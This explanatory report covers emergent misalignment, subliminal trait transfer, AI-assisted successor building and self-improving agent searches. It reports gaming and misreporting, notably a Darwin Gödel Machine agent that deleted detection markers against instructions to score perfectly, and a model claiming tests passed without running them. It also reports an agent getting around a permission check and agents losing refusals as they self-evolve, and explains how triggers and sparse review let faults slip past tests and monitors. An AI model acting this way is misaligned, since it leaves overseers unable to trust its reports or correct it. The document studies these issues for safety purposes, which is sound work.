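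Insecure code is one of several kinds of training data that can make a model broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the insecure-code result at OpenAI and then tried eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when checking training data by eye.

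Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they suspect that the model already represents something like broad misalignment, which makes it easy for training to produce. They found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona" feature. Shifting the original model's activity along this direction made it misbehave, and shifting the misaligned models' activity the opposite way suppressed the misbehaviour.

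The risk of this misalignment depends partly on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and on 12 open models, using two random seeds for each open model and 240 test prompts. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so on both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run on DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions had measurably worsened. Across the affected runs, stopping at the last point before misalignment appeared kept 93 per cent of the skill on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

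That conclusion is probably too optimistic, because stopping training early may sometimes hide the problem without removing it. In the researchers' own tests with adversarial prompts, Qwen3-235B, one of the two consistently affected models, behaved much like the fully trained version even when they had stopped its training early.

It is similarly doubtful whether further training fully repairs a model. Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) followed insecure-code training with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models then appeared aligned on the standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, which resembled the original training data.

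Diluting the bad data had much the same result. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions and 22.3 per cent of the time with the coding prompt. In another test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" control data does become misaligned if the questions contain cues from the training prompts.

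This weakens people's control over a variant at the point where they have most of it, when they decide whether to use it. They base that decision on tests, and a test without the cue that triggers the fault will miss it. A company that sells a coding agent would be especially exposed, because its customers send code-related prompts all day. Earlier warning may be possible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores on the same prompts afterwards.

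### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Unlike in those experiments, a careful reader could find nothing wrong with the data used in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. An engineer instructs a teacher model to love a certain animal and then asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers. The engineer then trains a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student is not given the instruction about the animal. After training, the engineer asks the student about its favourite animal. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9 per cent of the base model's answers and 50.4 per cent of the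 student's.

A proof by Cloud and colleagues partly explains this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective. Roughly, whatever changed the teacher's animal preferences also slightly changed the numbers it produced, and learning to match those numbers pulls the student in the same direction. The proof doesn't establish how large the effect will be, but it fits the observation in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

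The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found that it rose and then fell as the adapter's rank increased. The wolf figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 at rank 32 and 22.0 at rank 256, and the effect vanished under full fine-tuning. When they removed the standard instruction used in the prompt during training, the rank-32 figure dropped to 12.9 per cent. They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of adapters and an unreliable way for traits to spread. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training, but treats this as evidence of how the mechanism works.

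Even if Nief and colleagues are right, the result matters in practice because adapters are such a common way to make variants. It is also unclear whether the limitation holds for the largest commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. They trained these models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish the details of how that service fine-tunes a model.

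Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as harmless ones, such as a love of wolves. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier experiments passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Cloud and colleagues transmitted misalignment. The student may also pick up a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a check for the teacher's known fault could miss what the student learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures this effect with a table of teacher traits against student answers.

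In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait survives when each student becomes the next teacher. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then used it as the first teacher in a chain of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on filtered numbers from the previous model in the chain. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer. Averaged over three chains, the share fell to 55.6 per cent in the first student and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

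When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction at the top of the prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. Adding one of these students' shift to the untouched base model made the base model talk about owls, even without the instruction. The student therefore still had the trait in some form, although a test of its behaviour would have missed it.

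The experiment used one model, one harmless trait and adapters throughout. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. That share was hard to predict. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every answer, yet the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent.

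### Who alters open-weight models, and who keeps track

Anyone can apply these methods to an open-weight model, and many people do. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025. In August 2026 it counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models, according to its report as quoted by Constellation Research. In the first seven months of 2026, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

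Counts of model variants depend heavily on who is counting and how. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that its Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* contrasts this with the figure on Hugging Face, which is roughly half that. Many of the derivatives may see little use. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads from its comparison. Public totals don't include variants that people make and keep on their own computers.

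Finding out who changed a model, and so who has any legal duties that come with changing it, has to start with what uploaders wrote down. On Hugging Face, a tag in a model's description can name the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to reconstruct family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. The Granite tree contained 147 models over five generations. If an uploader leaves out the tag, the model appears to have no parent.

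About 67 per cent of the models had a model card, the document meant to describe a model's uses, performance and risks, and half of those cards had 238 words or fewer. Over successive generations, cards tend to become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent model's licence. Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions such as licence, language and task, and found that models in the same family resemble one another more than random pairs do. A close match on these descriptions is weak evidence that two models share a dangerous flaw.

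The trees have four kinds of link, for fine-tunes, adapters, quantised copies and merges, but none shows which model produced the training data. Such a tree would show all ten students that Vo and colleagues trained in a chain as direct offspring of Qwen2.5-7B, with no link to the teacher that preferred owls.

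## How can AI systems help build successors under human authority?

In all five of those methods, a person picks the change and carries it out. An AI system can take over much of that work, including suggesting what to change, writing the training code, preparing the data and running the tests. The process is governed descendant creation, provided that people authorise the finished successor before it runs outside testing. Suppose the company's coding agent, now at version 2, helps build version 3.

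### From proposal to withdrawal

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* divides a round of improvement into three operations: an updater generates candidate changes, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and a final step commits the chosen change to the system. A company that sells the improved system has more steps, and at each one there is a different thing people need to be able to refuse.

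The agent has read a year of failed repairs, and it begins by proposing to train version 3 on the hardest ones and give it a new tool for editing databases. A person must be able to refuse the aim as well as the method, and to turn down the database tool while accepting the rest. Refusing at this stage wastes the least work, because version 3 does not exist yet.

In the building stage, the agent writes the training code, assembles the data and starts the run. People must be able to refuse the computing budget, stop the run before it finishes and exclude any data source. The power to exclude data is easy to neglect. *Evolutionary Safety* describes a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves the workaround as a reusable skill and earns a high score with it. A model trained on records of that work may learn to do the same. Removing those records before training is much easier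 than finding the learned behavior in the trained weights.

Version 3 then runs in a closed test environment. The person in charge must be able to reject version 3 despite a good result and order different tests from someone who did not help build it. This matters most when version 2 wrote the tests. *Evolutionary Safety* uses the term "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria for accepting updates, and warns that revising an evaluator with outputs it selected earlier can reinforce its blind spots. A fixed set of tests that the agent cannot edit prevents this drift, but those tests can still be biased from the start.

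At the authorisation step, the release manager must be free to refuse a system that passed every test, without having to prove it dangerous. If the manager must approve every system that passes, the people who wrote the tests decide what is released.

A limited release might give version 3 to 1 per cent of customers, without the database tool. At this step, people can refuse to expand the release. It is safer for the trial to end on a set date unless someone extends it, because the old version then stays in place if a busy manager does nothing.

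Withdrawal means taking version 3 out of use, along with everything it has made, including its helpers and the notes it passed to them, and going back to version 2. The company therefore has to keep version 2 in working order and keep enough staff who can run the servers without version 3. A company that has handed all its operations to the new system may be unable to shut it down without severely disrupting those operations.

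### How much of the work AI systems now do

The most detailed figures come from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

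Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines without measuring their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that access to its model Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by about four, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Estimates for research as a whole are lower still. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Globaia, an educational site, reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, conducted a review inside Anthropic between August and October and estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled. This account is second-hand, but its estimate is much closer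 to Anthropic's August estimate than to the eightfold figure.

Claude does best when a person has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to speed it up. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

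A more open-ended project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

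The evidence that Claude can also choose the direction of research is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher chose badly, the figure can be used to compare one model with the next but doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

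In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

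The 26% figure doesn't mean that Claude built a quarter of its successor alone. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that no standard method exists and that AI systems help to judge the work of AI systems. Work at AL4 fits within governed descendant creation, but a successor that AI developed and deployed at AL5 would fit only if an accountable person had approved the terms of its release beforehand.

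OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a more independent system, by March 2028.

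Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Jungco cautions against reading this as three extra researchers for each person, since an agent can spend a day on an experiment that turns out to be useless. Fortune (2026) highlighted OpenAI's admission in the same post that it does not yet know how to reach full and aligned recursive self-improvement safely.

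Both companies evaluate their own work, partly with their own models. Several quite different measures show the same trend, so the trend is believable, but the exact levels are much less reliable. According to these figures, AI systems do a large share of the building and testing, while people still set most of the aims and decide on release.

### Dividing authority among descendants

Approving each successor on its merits can fail when there are several. Suppose the coding agent may spend 1,000 dollars and holds 5 slots, each allowing one instance to run at a time. It forks into four descendants, and the company's software gives each one a copy of its parent's grant. The four can now spend 4,000 dollars and fill 20 slots in total, even though no single agent has broken its limit, as with the helpers that start helpers of their own.

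Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose that a fork should divide authority and never copy it. If the parent's grant was B and it has already spent s, the budgets of its four children must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≤ B − s.

A parent that had spent 200 of its 1,000 dollars could leave 200 dollars to each of four children, and might divide its 5 slots among them as 2, 1, 1 and 1. A child with one slot could not fork into two running agents, because only one of them could hold the slot. Across the whole lineage, the amount already spent plus the amount live members can still spend must stay within the original grant.

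A ledger outside the agents' reach records each generation, its one parent and what it holds. A second program, the broker, handles every payment or other protected action and checks the ledger when each request is made. Zhu and Wang assume that the agents may be hostile and may rewrite any part of themselves, so the scheme does not depend on the agents behaving well.

When version 3 replaces version 2, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step. If these were two steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to spend. Zhu and Wang killed the process at 16 points during a handover. It recovered to the complete earlier state 12 times and to the complete later state the other 4.

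A fork also retires the parent. To start helpers and carry on working, an agent must therefore take one of the shares itself, as a new generation. Permissions need the same care as money. If one child may read customers' records and another may send files to outside addresses, together they can leak records that neither could leak alone. The broker therefore checks the whole action, including the data, the destination and the purpose, and allows it only if a single current grant covers all of it.

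Rollback, the return to an earlier version, could also refill an agent's budget. Suppose the agent has 1,000 dollars on Monday and spends 900 by Friday, and the company then restores Monday's version. Under the scheme, the restored agent counts as a new generation and needs a new approval, even if its files match Monday's exactly. The 900 dollars stay spent, and any permission revoked during the week stays revoked.

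An administrator can withdraw authority from a whole branch by marking one ancestor's grant as revoked. Each descendant's record lists all its ancestors, so the broker refuses the next request from any descendant, including one that was offline when the grant was revoked. Nobody has to find the descendant's process first. The process may keep running, but it cannot take protected actions unless an independent source issues a new grant.

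Zhu and Wang tested the scheme on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it decided all of them as intended. A simpler rule that checked each successor only against its parent's ceiling got 29 right, missing the copied budget and two cases of inherited authority. A rule that refused every altered successor got 18 right because it also blocked the legitimate improvements. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the simplified alternatives, so the scores show that the design works as they intended but provide little evidence of how it would work inside a large company.

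The prototype also doesn't verify who is calling it, and its guarantees hold only for actions that pass through the broker. An agent that spends with a password it found in a customer's file bypasses the ledger, which is one way authority can leak from an approved population. The ledger checks only that approval came from someone outside the control of whoever proposed the system, so approval from a clone of the agent under another name doesn't count. It doesn't assess whether version 3 deserves approval.

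### Why an agent may be unable to vouch for its successor

Zhu and Wang exclude version 2 from judging version 3 for security reasons, even though it knows more about version 3 than anyone else does. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a logical difficulty that would remain even if the agent judging its successor were entirely honest.

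Suppose an idealised agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action serves its goal. For example, version 2 of this agent publishes a repair only if it has proved in T that the repair leaves customers' data intact. Version 3 will follow the same rule and also use T, but it will find repairs that version 2 cannot foresee. Before switching on version 3, version 2 must prove that those repairs will be safe.

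It can't check them one at a time, because it doesn't know what they are, so it has to argue in general terms. Version 3 will publish only what T proves safe. Whatever T proves is true. Therefore, whatever version 3 publishes will be safe. The second step is the one that T cannot supply. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any such system capable of ordinary arithmetic,

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P,

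where □P stands for "T proves P". In plain words, T can certify that a proof of P would be reliable only if it can already prove P. For a repair that nobody has yet thought of, version 2 has no proof, and so it cannot give the certificate. Nor would it help to build a T that trusts all its own proofs. Such a system would certify that a proof of 0 = 1 would be reliable, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

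An agent that reasons in a formal system T can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because T can often prove that the weaker system is sound. But that successor could then approve only a version that is weaker still. Each generation would be able to prove less than its parent, even though the programme is meant to improve them.

Several partial solutions exist. Designers can start with a tall stack of systems, each able to verify the one below it, but the stack lasts for only a limited number of generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also examined constructions in which a system's strength depends on a number left unspecified in its description, so successive agents can share the same description while the number falls. None of these technical workarounds lets an agent fully trust another agent as strong as itself.

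Another approach does not require certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. In a precise sense, it learns to trust its own later judgements. This guarantee holds in the long run, but it doesn't establish how good those judgements will be by the time of a particular release.

A simpler remedy is to keep a checker in place. If version 3 must submit its proof before each repair, version 2 or a small fixed program can check that proof without needing a general theorem about version 3's reliability. The drawback is that the checker, much like the broker in Zhu and Wang's scheme, must be involved in every action.

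Current AI systems don't act on formal proofs, and companies judge successors by testing them, so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from building version 3. It does rule out a very strong kind of assurance. If a developer announced that its model had proved an equally capable successor trustworthy in everything it might do, there would be good reason to ask which assumptions the proof relied on.

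### Reproduction in one place

If agents can't be the final judges of their descendants, people have to control the place where descendants are made. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Robot Evolution* for physical robots that reproduce. A program mutates a robot's digital design or mixes it with another robot's, and machines then build the offspring. Engineers design this process instead of the robots themselves, which weakens their influence on the result.

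As a first safeguard, Eiben and colleagues suggest making it impossible for robots to reproduce "in the wild". New robots would come only from a reproduction centre with 3D printers and automated assembly. The centre could count the robots, limit how many it made in a day and test each one before releasing it. Staff could examine a design before it was built and destroy the design if it failed a safety test. A kill switch would halt all reproduction but would not affect robots that had already left the centre.

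Eiben and colleagues expect an evolving population to press against such limits. They think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce outside the centre, and they suggest controlling the supply of some ingredient that every robot needs as a second barrier. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing their operating data, which a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box could partly prevent. Robots might also evolve features that people find lovable, such as big eyes, which could make people hesitate to use the switch. Staff would have to check every newborn robot for a wish to reproduce only at the centre, because evolution could remove that wish even if the first robots had it.

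For AI systems, the counterpart of the centre would be a single service that holds the weights and the only keys for starting a new instance. This arrangement suits training a large model, which needs a great deal of computing equipment in one place, but it suits copying much less well. A robot's offspring needs a printer, motors and a battery, whereas anyone who obtains a weights file can copy it without building anything, so central control lasts only until someone outside the service obtains the weights.

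Eiben and colleagues also ask who would be responsible for what the centre releases. They borrow a standard from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires that the process follow human interests and be traceable to at least one person who understands how it works and what it means morally. A centre helps with the first requirement because its staff can watch what comes out and stop it. Eiben and colleagues concede that the second requirement is not yet met, because nobody understands well enough how such robots evolve.

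### When approval becomes a formality

The most serious objection to governed descendant creation is that approval can become a formality, because of the same gap in understanding. If AI systems do most of the work faster than people can follow, the manager responsible for approving version 3 can still refuse it but has no grounds for doing so.

People already review very little of what AI agents do at Anthropic, according to the company's figures. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per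 thousand are flagged. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one or two million. These figures cover the agents' daily actions rather than decisions to release a model, but a successor is built through such actions.

Code review is under the same strain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose writing code once took 80 per cent of the time and reviewing it took 20 per cent. If writing becomes eight times faster, the whole process takes 30 per cent of the original time, which makes it about 3.3 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the process would be only 5 times faster. Any further gain would have to come from spending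 less human time on each review.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. A retrospective test found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, all of which the company's engineers had missed. This is a real improvement, but most of the bugs would still have got through. When Claude reviews changes that Claude wrote, the reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the writer.

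The objection is right that no release manager will read all the code behind a large model again. But people can refuse a system without following every step of how it was built, if the process gives them smaller questions that they can answer.

Under staged verification, a successor gains powers only when the evidence from one stage supports moving to the next. Version 3 first works on old bugs in a sealed environment, then on live requests while customers still receive version 2's answers. It then serves 1 per cent of customers, and finally everyone. A mistaken approval can do only as much harm as the powers of that stage allow. Close human reading of samples is still useful. If 1 per cent of version 3's repairs contain a particular fault, a careful engineer who reads 300 repairs chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 repairs,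 the chance is only 3 per cent.

Staging therefore works well against common faults and poorly against rare ones. It works even less well against faults that need a trigger, like those of the fine-tuned models described earlier, because the trigger may never occur in the early stages.

A company can test its approval process by submitting candidates with known faults, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they reject. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want developers to track broader trends too, including whether the ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with its acceleration. They argue that capability benchmarks, the main data now available, may not reflect this. One of their proposed metrics is the capital share of spending on AI research, which would rise as companies spent more on computing and less on researchers.

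Evidence from staged verification is meant to support a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases. For a training run, the safety case has to be ready before the run begins, since a model may be able to do harm during training or when only staff can use it.

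The main claim for version 3 might be that the training run cannot harm anyone outside the company. This would rest on narrower claims that the training machines have no route to the internet, that staff will test a saved version every day, and that they will stop the run if its score on a hacking test passes a set level. A manager who can't read the training code can still ask who tried to break out of the network, and when. The builders have the burden of proof, so a missing answer is enough reason for the manager to refuse.

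Outside reviewers can also find gaps in such an argument, as METR did with the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes the report's use of a staff survey, because METR's own research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar questions. It also says the argument overlooks the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before it is fully automated. Neither criticism requires reading Claude's code line by line. The report's claims cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Mythos Preview, so a stronger successor needs a new argument.

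Safety cases only partly answer the objection. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer may argue that a system can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. People can test the first two arguments fairly directly. The third is harder to test, for the same reasons that hidden faults are hard to find, and the fourth again has the manager relying on an AI system's word when signing off.

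Before that point, slowing down is still an option. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research. If a developer crossed one, incentives would push it to move computing power and staff from that work into either spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or research that makes further automation safer. In the coding agent example, the company would delay version 3 and sell version 2 to more customers or improve its tests.

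## What do people control when a search or an agent makes the changes?

Approving every successor is practical when a company releases a few versions a year. An automated search may test hundreds of variants in a night, so people approve the search as a whole. They control it by deciding beforehand how to score variants, how large the budget is, what environment the variants run in, and who decides whether a winner goes into service.

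Most of these searches repeat the same loop:

1. Keep an archive of systems and their scores.
2. Choose one or more of them as parents.
3. Alter each parent to produce offspring.
4. Run the offspring on a test and score them.
5. Add some of the offspring to the archive.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The simplest version keeps only the best system found so far. It can get stuck because some improvements depend on an earlier change that made the system worse, and this version discards such changes. A larger archive lets the program return to an unpromising system later.

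### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each rewrite on coding tasks instead. The search changes only the harness, while the weights of the existing commercial models it uses stay frozen.

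The archive starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, the program picks parents from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent then makes the requested change to its own code. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main run, about half of the children met this condition.

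The program picks parents at random, with weights that favour strong agents and agents with few children. An agent's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four working children, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets about 0.05, so it still has a real chance. The best agent of the main run descended from two agents that had scored below their own parents.

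The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0 per cent on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a second search raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes behind these gains included editing single lines instead of whole files, and attempting a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

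Zhang and colleagues also ran simplified versions of the search. The best SWE-bench score was 39.0 per cent when the original agent made all the changes, and 23.0 per cent when there was no archive and each agent could build only on the latest version. This suggests that both the archive and the self-modification helped. But the full search took two weeks and cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for each simplified version, so some of its advantage may have come from spending more.

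Another possible weakness is that o1 could see the benchmark's private tests when it suggested improvements. The researchers looked for memorised answers in the agents' code and found none. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, even though Polyglot was not used to select it. This is good evidence that the gains did not come only from leaked tests.

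People kept close control of this search. They chose the benchmarks and the number of rounds. They also wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, and the agents could not edit those rules. Every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit and restricted network access. The archive recorded each change, and nobody used the resulting agents on real software.

Even so, one agent gamed its score. In a separate run, the researchers tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents. In long conversations, it sometimes made up a command and its result, and reported that all tests had passed when it had run nothing. To detect this, the harness added special markers whenever the model used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use.

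One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to find and the fault remained. Another agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, but a search that released its top scorer without further review would have released the first agent. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it.

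### Programs, merged weights and changing evaluators

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies a similar loop to computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score alternatives. Language models propose edits, and the search builds on the ones that score well. The search changes only the program, not the models that write the edits, so the result is a new AI variant only if the program is part of an AI system. The user controls the score, the computing budget and the machines that run the tests, and decides whether to adopt the result. This kind of search is easiest to trust when the score measures exactly what the user wants, such as the running time of a program whose answers another program can check.

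Evolutionary model merging searches for a good way to combine the weights of existing models. The program can set a separate mixing number λ for each layer instead of one for the whole model, so merging two 32-layer models takes a list of 32 numbers. It starts with random lists, builds and tests the merged models, and then makes new lists by mixing and slightly altering the best ones. Merging needs no training, so testing uses most of the computation. People pick the parent models, the test questions and the number of candidates. The search produces a model file, which someone then has to run.

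In these searches, the scoring method usually stays the same throughout. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) instead lets the evaluators evolve together with the agents they score. It divides the search into epochs and keeps the objective fixed within each one, so that candidates are scored the same way, but the objective may change between epochs. This allows searches on tasks such as writing papers and proofs, which no fixed test can score directly. On two coding benchmarks, where correct answers exist, the resulting agents beat those from an earlier search method.

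People still control the standard here, but less directly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of how researchers test self-improving systems, that each new evaluator has to pass a check against fixed objective results or human labels. This check protects the choice of evaluator better than it protects the grades the evaluator then gives. The panel that scored the evolved proof-writing agent included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the agent scored 4.03 and a system designed by people scored 4.08, so the agent matched the human design but did not beat it. The experimenters set the budgets and gave equal amounts to the runs with evolving and frozen evaluators. As with the other searches, using a winner outside the experiment is a separate decision.

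### Agents that change while in use

All of these searches keep testing separate from use. An agent that rewrites its own memory, tools or instructions while it serves customers does not, because a change made in one job can affect the next. People still decide which parts it may edit, which feedback it receives and which permissions it has. But the score is now whatever feedback the work brings in, such as a customer's rating, and a bad change does its harm before anyone has tested it.

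Several experiments suggest that agents can become less safe in this way. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (how it orders and combines steps). They call the harmful results "misevolution". Most of these results did not require an attacker.

To test memory, they had a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a benchmark of software repairs three times and write down strategies it found useful. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those notes. To test workflow, they used AFlow, a program that searches for the best arrangement of steps, and ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary coding exercises. They also tried a simple remedy in each case, telling the first agent to treat its notes as reference material only and the second to consider safety when it combined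 answers.

| Change and measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refuses harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: carries out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refuses harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carries out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The harmless-looking workflow that won generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed. For a request to write malicious software, that could be the version that worked. The memory result is harder to interpret because some of the drop may come from placing a page of coding advice before a harmful coding request, regardless of what the agent had learned from experience.

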